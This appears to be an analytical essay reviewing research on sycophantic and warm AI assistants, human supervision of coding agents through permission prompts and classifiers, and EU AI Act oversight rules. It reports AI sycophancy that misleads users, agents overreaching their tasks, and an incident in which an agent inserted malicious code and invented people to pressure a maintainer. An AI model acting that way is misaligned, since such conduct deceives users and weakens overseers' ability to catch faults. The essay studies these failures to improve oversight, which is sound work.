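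Opening a page doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In the same experiment, people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall, but no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. Their advantage may therefore come from being the kind of person who seeks a second AI's opinion.

### Agreement has a stronger effect than tone

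One experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied agreement and warmth separately. The 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read an AI's reply that either took their side or didn't, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one.

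People whose AI took their side felt about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The style of the reply did not significantly affect either result. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat, and an agreeable AI made them feel about 1 point more in the right.

In three experiments with 2,405 people, participants trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, according to a 2025 preprint of this research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

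These findings don't measure checking, and nobody could have looked up online who was right in these quarrels. But the preprint also found that the agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Someone who reads a one-sided reply has less reason to suspect there is another side to look for.

Tone seems to have changed people's answers in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues but not their judgements in the one by Cheng and colleagues. The first result may be due to chance. Or tone may matter mainly when people have to choose between conflicting sources, since Cheng and colleagues' participants had only one reply to consider.

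### People rated the accurate assistant lower

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of an assistant based on GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the one without special instructions 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

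Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and satisfying than each of the others, by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They also trusted it less than the version without instructions. A developer who chose among the four versions by user ratings would therefore reject the one that best resisted pressure to give wrong answers.

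People's opinions changed about equally often with every version. They lost confidence in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% with the uninstructed one, although the evidence for an overall difference was borderline after correcting for multiple tests. That could matter for oversight because doubt may lead people to look for evidence, but Naveed and Fain did not measure whether anyone did.

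In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the assistants. The accurate version led people to add about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails did not differ detectably in quality. On a five-point scale, the 95% interval for the accurate version ran from 0.13 points worse than the uninstructed version to 0.18 points better, so any difference was probably small. The emails were complaints about the wrong headphones and a noisy neighbour, and many people may not have needed much help with them.

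The ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants never saw how the assistants did on the factual questions. The instructions also changed both the assistants' tone and how readily they agreed, and Naveed and Fain accept that they can't tell which change people disliked.

These studies provide good experimental evidence that agreement raises trust, but only the correlation that Yazan and colleagues found suggests that trust in turn reduces checking. That correlation may arise simply because people who dislike searching are readier to say that they trust chatbots.

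### Students misled by an agreeable helper

The experiment closest to code review is in *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-four students had 10 to 15 minutes to improve each of two machine-learning programs, which each contained four planted errors. They worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them.

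With the correcting chatbot, the students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. The students followed unhelpful advice in about 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the correcting one.

This is a large effect, but students followed both chatbots' advice about equally often and brought similar numbers of mistaken ideas to each. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was worse. The experiment therefore measures the harm from accepting bad advice, and can't show whether agreement made students check less. The closest measure of attention was a questionnaire, in which students reported being more mentally engaged with the correcting chatbot, though they may have felt that way because they were making progress.

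The design also brought out as much sycophancy as possible. Bo and colleagues had the students write down their theories before using the chatbot and encouraged them to ask it about those theories. In pilot tests, when people just asked what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved alike. A developer who asks an agent "why does this crash?" gives it less to agree with than one who asks "it's the cache, isn't it?"

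Most students (71%) didn't notice the sycophancy. Half saw no difference between the chatbots, and another five mentioned only differences such as formatting or depth of explanation. The students rated both chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

Some students said that an upbeat, agreeable tone in everyday chatbots makes them suspicious. One said that "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt" and that they would rather have a rude chatbot. But the same student blamed their own uninformed questions for their poor result with the sycophantic chatbot. Two others said that a friendly tone encouraged them to ask more. Flattery may put some people on their guard, but being generally suspicious of it didn't always help them recognise it.

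Correcting users doesn't always work either. Bo and colleagues describe a student who insisted that a model was not overfitting (learning its training data too closely to work well on new data). The correcting chatbot rightly said that it was, but the student ignored this advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

### Warm models need more checking

Yazan and colleagues set both chatbots to be wrong equally often, but training a model to be warm can make it wrong more often. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models on real conversations in which the AI's replies had been rewritten to be warmer. They compared each warm model with its original on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

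The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user said they were sad. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average in the main analysis. When the researchers retrained three of the models to be cold instead, error rates mostly stayed about the same or fell, so retraining alone doesn't explain the extra errors.

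Some of these errors are easy to accept because they sound considerate. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) quotes a warm model that was asked whether the Moon landings were real. It replied that there were many differing opinions and that some people had doubts, while the original model simply said yes.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not users, so they did not measure how much people check. But under the checking rule, their result means that people should check a warm model more than its neutral original. If people check both equally, as Yazan and colleagues' participants may have done, they could be checking the warm one too little.

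Suppose a neutral assistant is wrong 12% of the time and its user accepts 40% of the wrong answers. About 5% of all answers are then both wrong and accepted. If a warmer version is wrong 19% of the time and the user still accepts 40% of its errors, the figure rises to 8%. If warmth also raises the share of errors they accept to 58%, it reaches 11%. This calculation combines results from two very different experiments, so it only illustrates how the two effects could add up.

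### Longer use and professional work

Almost all of these experiments lasted an hour or two at most, and a friendly manner may lose its appeal over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Some versions tried to build a relationship with the user by joking, simulating emotion and claiming to have personal experiences, while others were cold and formal.

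In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, and over the month people found these versions no more helpful. But they reported relying on them slightly more (2.7 points). This measure included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, so a higher score doesn't show that people checked less. The results suggest that a single session doesn't reliably predict how people will treat a friendly assistant after a month.

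The participants in these experiments were also students or members of the public, and little depended on their answers. A doctor or a senior developer has more to lose from a mistake and knows more about the work. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions checked facts less, and did worse, when they had access to an AI. But that experiment did not test whether a friendlier AI makes the problem worse.

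Expertise might help people judge answers without making them check more. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about AI were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but no more likely to look anything up. In Bo and colleagues' study of students, sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of frequent chatbot users, but neither chatbot experience nor knowledge of machine learning predicted who noticed it.

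Researchers could test professionals by giving radiologists draft reports with planted errors. Half the drafts would have neutral wording, and half would praise the radiologist's earlier findings. The researchers would record which scans the radiologists opened, how long they kept each one open, and how many errors they caught.

### Accepting more without looking less

The experiments with human participants measured different things:

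| Study | What differed | Checking | Agreement or opinions | Trust or satisfaction | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Tone | No clear effect, but a wide margin of error | More agreement with a warm chatbot's wrong answers | Not compared between chatbots | No clear effect on accuracy |
| Ouyang and Narechania | The product | References used less than 25% of the time | Not compared | Satisfaction mostly above 4 out of 5 | Not measured |
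| Cheng and colleagues | Agreement and tone, separately | Not measured | Agreement made people surer they were right; tone did not | More trust in an agreeable AI | No factual answer to score |
| Naveed and Fain | Agreement and tone, together | Not measured | No clear effect on how often opinions changed | Lower for the accurate version | No clear effect on writing quality |
| Bo and colleagues | Agreement with mistakes | Not measured | More following of bad advice | No clear difference | Much worse with the sycophantic chatbot |

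The first way engagement tuning was proposed to weaken oversight was by making a product so pleasing that people feel less need to check it. Only Yazan and colleagues varied how pleasing the assistant was and recorded whether people checked, and they found no clear effect. There is better evidence that pleasing assistants change what people accept. Warmth may make people more likely to believe a wrong answer even after they have searched, and a sycophantic assistant can give them a worse answer without their noticing that it is worse.

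If so, a company could miss the problem by counting how often overseers open a file or follow a link. These numbers could stay the same while the catch rate falls, because the overseers look at the evidence and then give a friendly assistant the benefit of the doubt. Asking overseers whether they trust the assistant wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either, since the students in Bo and colleagues' study rated both chatbots as equally reliable but did far worse with one of them.

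People often check something by asking the assistant itself, and sycophancy weakens that check too. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to send the chatbot a message and less likely to consult anything else. If a developer suggests the wrong cause of a bug and the agent agrees, the developer may feel they have a second opinion when the agent has only repeated theirs.

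## How well do people supervise the coding agents they use every day?

Most experiments on warm and agreeable assistants measured what people believed. Coding agents allow a more direct test of oversight. They can request a developer's permission hundreds of times a day, so a researcher can insert one dangerous request among the routine ones and count how many developers refuse it.

### One dangerous command

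Anthropic tested how well people supervise a coding agent before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

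Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The classifier and the testers therefore tended to miss the same commands. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have stopped only six more commands.

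### A test with nothing at stake

With so many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two points either way. A bigger worry is that Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result in a post announcing the change that the result supports. The post gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

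The testers also had little to lose, because they were working on someone else's code. Under the checking rule, even a short check isn't worthwhile if the overseer loses nothing by missing a fault. A developer whose own database is at risk has much more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, so the artificial setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate.

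People can supervise much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and refused about 6% of the necessary actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

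Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and overreach was so common that refusing was a normal part of the task. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a series of good ones.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is hard to say how much less sensitive they were. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their d′ was about 0.8. If they refused one in 550, it was about 1.8, the same as in Yan's study, which would mean they could tell good commands from bad ones as well as Yan's participants could but had become very reluctant to refuse anything.

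### Who reaches the fiftieth prompt?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving too many of them.

Refusals could also fall later in the session because of differences between testers. Suppose half of them read the prompts and refuse the dangerous command 29% of the time, while the other half click through quickly and refuse it 5% of the time. Early in the session, the average is 17%. If the careful readers run out of time before the fiftieth prompt, only the quick clickers are left, and the average falls to 5% although nobody's attention has changed. Anthropic could check this by looking only at testers who got past 50 prompts and comparing those who saw the dangerous command early with those who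 saw it late.

Even if the whole decline is real, it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 approvals, because at the early rate of 17% the testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Five out of six testers who met the command early also approved it. They may have brought a habit of approving commands without checking them from their ordinary work, or never have thought that checking was part of the job.

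### Approvals, rules and bypasses

Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but careful users might approve just as many if nearly all the requests were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. If Anthropic counted both the same way, the refusal rate has more than halved. Users may have become careless, or the agent may have made fewer requests that they didn't want.

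Users are more willing to reject Claude's plans (39%), perhaps as much because of the information they are given as because of how much attention they pay. A plan explains in ordinary sentences what the agent intends to do, whereas most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

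Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell what an approval prompt authorises. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports of agents damaging files. Users' review of the agent played a part in 105 reports. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The reports all involve damage, so they don't show how often such prompts cause harm.

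Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run any code.

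Users switch off prompts deliberately, and sometimes it is sensible to do so. An agent working in an isolated environment can do little damage, and 82% of the developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to grant permission there. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users have left on.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

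About 77% of the developers said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers had done this, far more of them would probably have refused. Developers may be more careful on their own machines, or they may be describing how they would like to behave.

Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. A tool that learned from a tired user's approvals would stop asking about requests that the user was no longer reading.

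### Testing the code and missing the defect

Someone who reviews finished code has more time and more evidence than someone who approves a command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect, and one that visibly failed the supplied checks. The researchers had warned the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

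One of the silent defects made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but a programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

Participants fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The fix rate ranged from 8% for a timetable program to 75% for the billing program. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

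Few of these failures came from doing nothing, since participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 attempts. In 23 attempts, they took only generic steps, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had performed. In the second round, participants checked no more often, but their checks were more relevant and they understood the results better. They may have learned from the feedback or from practice. Either way, unwillingness to check was not their main problem in the first round.

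Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. Participants also went without typing for a larger share of the time on successful tasks, possibly because they were reading or thinking.

### After a failure

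Seeing the agent fail may have made participants more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct program came in between. For many users of coding agents, one good result can be enough to restore trust.

But the 9% comes from only six people. If the 11 tasks were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 40%. The result is also odd, because participants who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in that round fixed about 39% of silent defects. If the effect of a failure merely wore off, people should have returned to roughly that level, not fallen far below it. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they too call it only suggestive.

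Two thirds of the programs in the experiment were defective. In everyday work, an overseer may see far fewer faults, and rare faults are easier to miss. But participants said the tasks felt unimportant, so programmers might try harder on code they had to maintain.

The researchers had earlier interviewed 12 other people about their everyday use of AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background, and another did something else until the result was ready. Nobody measured how well these two caught mistakes, so the interviews show only that some users divide their attention this way.

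### Does overseeing an agent wear people out?

In a position paper that draws on existing research and reports no new experiment, Mitchell and colleagues blame failures of oversight mainly on how companies design and deploy agents. They point out that users must authorise an agent's actions, follow its plan and foresee what could go wrong while pursuing their own goals. The agent produces text, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can review them. Companies mostly measure speed, accuracy and output, and leave the checking to the user.

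Using coding agents every day may harm oversight in two ways. Users can tire of approving requests and stop paying attention. They can also gradually lose the skill they need to judge the agent's work, because they do less of that work themselves.

The evidence that people tire is stronger than the evidence that they lose skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%, which supports the claim that oversight depends on skill in the underlying task. But people with more experience of using agents did no worse than others. The study had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and a single session can't show the effects of years of delegation.

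Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it reads well, the company counts the approval as a success, and training then favours confident summaries and simple plans, which are even easier to approve. Cursor's training includes the first part of this loop, but nobody has shown that the agent's new style makes users check less or that their approvals then push the style further.

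A company with the right data could track whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If the output did change in this way, the company would still have to rule out other causes, such as users leaving their simplest requests until the end of the day.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Participants in the second round of *Looks Fine to Me* improved within a single session, which gives the objection some support. But the researchers had told them which of their programs had failed, whereas a developer may not learn about a missed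 defect until months later, if at all.

### Engagement tuning or repetition?

None of these studies varied how hard an agent tried to please its user. The decline among Anthropic's testers, if real, shows the effect of repeated requests, and the pattern after visible failures, if real, shows how quickly reliable work can restore trust. One of the 12 interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* described the change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A blunt agent that asked as often and failed as rarely could have the same effect.

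Permission prompts are also among the least engaging parts of a coding agent. They exist to protect users, who go out of their way to avoid them. Yet people answering these prompts had the lowest catch rate in these studies. Oversight can therefore fail badly without any engagement tuning, which makes it harder to show that tuning adds to the problem.

Training an agent on user approval could still weaken supervision if it hides the agent's faults, because the user would see longer runs of apparent success and feel less need to check. No study of coding agents has tested this.

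A company may also reduce the number of interruptions because users dislike them. This is plainly happening, and auto mode is the best-documented example.

### The case for fewer prompts

Even if the tester study exaggerates how bad people are at reading prompts, the gap between the testers and the classifier is large. A quarter of sessions began with checks bypassed, and without an automated check those sessions would have had none. Auto mode also suspends any of the user's own rules that are broad enough to let any code through. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks.

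People might also read prompts more carefully if they got fewer of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who gets three hundred and approves a malicious action near the end. On this argument, asking a person about everything can be less safe than asking about a few things.

Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people supervise better when they see fewer prompts. For a second group, a model approved the routine actions, so people saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but still saw all seven cases of overreach. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw all 18 prompts. A third group set their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts, but blocked only about 40%. They had mostly chosen "ask me", and they usually said yes when asked.

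Yan's results show that cutting the number of prompts doesn't reliably make people stricter. But eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts could still help someone who would otherwise see hundreds. People's ratings of how much control they had didn't differ reliably between the three groups, although those who set their own rules blocked the least overreach.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users choose which mode to work in. One Gusto engineer told Anthropic that he turns off auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each step by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work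 where a mistake does serious harm.

### The case that satisfaction came first

A less flattering reading of the same facts is that Anthropic was mainly responding to users' dislike of interruptions. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro "hated babysitting approval prompts", and Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic gains from happier users and longer runs whether or not human review gets worse.

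Anthropic also compared auto mode only with its own existing prompts, not with clearer or less frequent ones. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often let users choose only between frequent approvals and an AI reviewer they may have little control over. Even if an AI reviewer does better than badly designed human review, better-designed human review might still work.

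Even in auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress. The user may then have to judge a series of risky requests after an hour of doing something else. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but a user who no longer follows each step may not notice when the work becomes high-stakes.

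Both readings can be true, because a company can remove prompts both to please its users and to make them safer. In Anthropic's favour, it tested a replacement and published the result, whereas Tesla relaxed its phone warnings without publishing any comparison of drivers' attention. The motives would be easier to tell apart if they conflicted, for instance if a prompt before every deletion prevented disasters but annoyed users. Anthropic's data don't include such a case.

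### A reviewer who said no

Human review does sometimes stop serious harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running cyber tests with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A student had spotted the malware and sent a warning, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). AISI says the margin was narrow in several of the cases it found, "resting on human vigilance".

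The maintainer was in a better position to refuse the code than most users of coding agents. They hadn't asked for it, didn't need it to finish a task, and were judging a contribution from a stranger. They also had help from someone who had examined the code independently.

The staff who started the agents were in a position closer to an ordinary user's. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but AISI discovered it only on July 28, when a general security alert flagged unusual network traffic. Inattention may not explain the delay, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A developer who leaves an agent working overnight and reads only its finished code is supervising it in much the same way.

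## What can make a human-in-the-loop safeguard work when attention is limited?

The maintainer who refused the rogue agent's code had no legal duty to check it, but European law will soon require companies to make sure that somebody can check the work of some AI systems.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. That description is broader than psychologists' use of the term, since it would also cover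 complacency.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watch list, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products the EU already regulates. Ordinary coding agents are in neither group.

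Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Companies therefore have little official guidance on what "effectively overseen" means in practice.

The awareness duty looks like the weakest part. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that awareness is hard to enforce. Warnings did make people less likely to adopt an AI's biases in three experiments in a medical setting, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). But in the life-support experiment, most of the students who had only been warned still overlooked the first fault the aid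 missed. Warnings may help people judge advice they are given more than they help them notice a missing alarm.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises what philosophers and psychologists have proposed an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to, control over their own state (not being exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 covers power and knowledge in some detail but has much less on fatigue and motivation, the two points at which engagement-optimised products would weaken oversight.

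### Green's objection

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people seem unable to provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the system, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the system went live.

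Anthropic's tester study supports Green's first point. The testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, so a company that presented them as its safeguard would be relying on people who failed to stop most such commands. The worry also extends beyond Europe. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

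There is still a good case for requiring oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against risks that technical measures can't remove. A person can also object to an unfair decision that breaks no programmed rule. A legal requirement stops companies from selling systems that nobody can halt, and a stop button is useful even to someone who wasn't watching when a problem began but learns of it from a customer or a news report.

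Gaube and colleagues also think some oversight can happen outside real time. In their framework, other people review a system's results over days or weeks and can have it retrained or redesigned. This work depends far less on anyone's attention at a particular moment, and it is close to what Green wants.

I think Green is right about how much credit human reviewers should get, but I see this as a reason to test them rather than remove them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. Experiments are needed to show whether anyone would press a stop button in time, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

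### Counting a human check

Engineers who add a second safeguard often multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. In the tester study, the automated check missed 11.0% of the dangerous commands and the testers missed 86.4%. Multiplying these gives 9.5%, or about 100 of the 1,053 commands. The number that got past both was 110.

The multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. If they had, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, or about 16. They caught 6, a shortfall that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. The correct calculation is

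P(both miss) = P(check misses) × P(person misses, given that the check missed)

Some dangerous commands are probably harder for both software and people to recognise. Multiplying the two miss rates ignores this, but the error is small here because the testers caught so little. It could be much larger with a good reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of dangerous commands overall, but only 40% of those that the automated check misses. Multiplying would predict that 2.2% of dangerous commands get past both, when the real figure would be 6.6%.

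It also matters who has the last word:

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped (of 1,053) |
|---|---|
| The person decides alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| The automated check decides alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either can stop a command | 943 (89.6%) |
| The person can overrule the check's blocks | 137 (13.0%) |

The last row assumes that the testers would have made the same choices if they had known the check had blocked the command, though they would probably have been more careful. Still, letting a tired user approve a blocked command could remove most of the protection. Anthropic has made some blocks harder to overrule. For example, the classifier never approves sending secrets to an outside service, so users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

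A human check adds most when the person has information that the software lacks. For example, a developer may know that a database with "test" in its name holds real customer records. A second reviewer likewise adds more when they have information that the first lacks. If the two people who must confirm a biometric match see the same blurred photograph beside the same confidence score, they are likely to make the same mistake.

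### Fewer and larger decisions

Suppose a developer can spare half an hour a day for oversight. That allows six seconds for each of 300 permission prompts, or three minutes for each of ten plans, which is enough to read a plan and think about it. Users do reject plans far more often than single commands, though partly because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

Faas and colleagues gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science only 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrated on borderline marks. These were design workshops, so they are better evidence of what reviewers find bearable than of how many errors reviewers catch.

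Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Software could help by comparing each action with the approved plan and stopping the agent if it deviates. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reviewing work in batches, where the agent shows all its changes together after finishing a logical unit. This works for edits that the developer can undo, but not for emails or payments, which need approval before they are sent.

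The main drawback is that people can miss a small fault in a large decision. A developer may approve a twelve-step plan with eleven sensible steps and not notice that the twelfth is faulty. Yan's experiment is another reason for caution, since people who saw fewer prompts were no stricter about the ones that remained.

### Screening that leaves people the serious cases

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. An automated check sends 50 of them to a reviewer, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Of those 50, 16% are dangerous, so the reviewer has good reason to read each one. If the reviewer instead looked at the 9,950 actions that the check had passed, only about one in 5,000 would be dangerous. What is known about rare faults suggests that this reviewer would soon stop looking.

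People should mostly review actions that the software flags as uncertain and actions that could have severe consequences, regardless of how it rates them. A small random sample of the actions it passes is also worth checking, without time pressure, to estimate what it misses.

Automated checks can improve in ways that tired people can't. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier for two weeks and shared the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were artificial, so the 7% doesn't predict how often the classifier fails in ordinary work.

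When an automated check sends reviewers only the doubtful cases, they get less practice. They also haven't followed the rest of the job, so they may need several minutes to work out what the agent was doing. Reviewers may also conclude that the software is handling everything. An organisation that installs such a check should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate again afterwards, instead of assuming it hasn't changed.

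### Planted faults

Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then show the screener a message that the weapon wasn't real. This measures how often the screener spots the inserted weapons and makes weapons appear more often. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting faults in AI output in the same way. A reviewer who missed a planted fault might get a break, a different task or more training.

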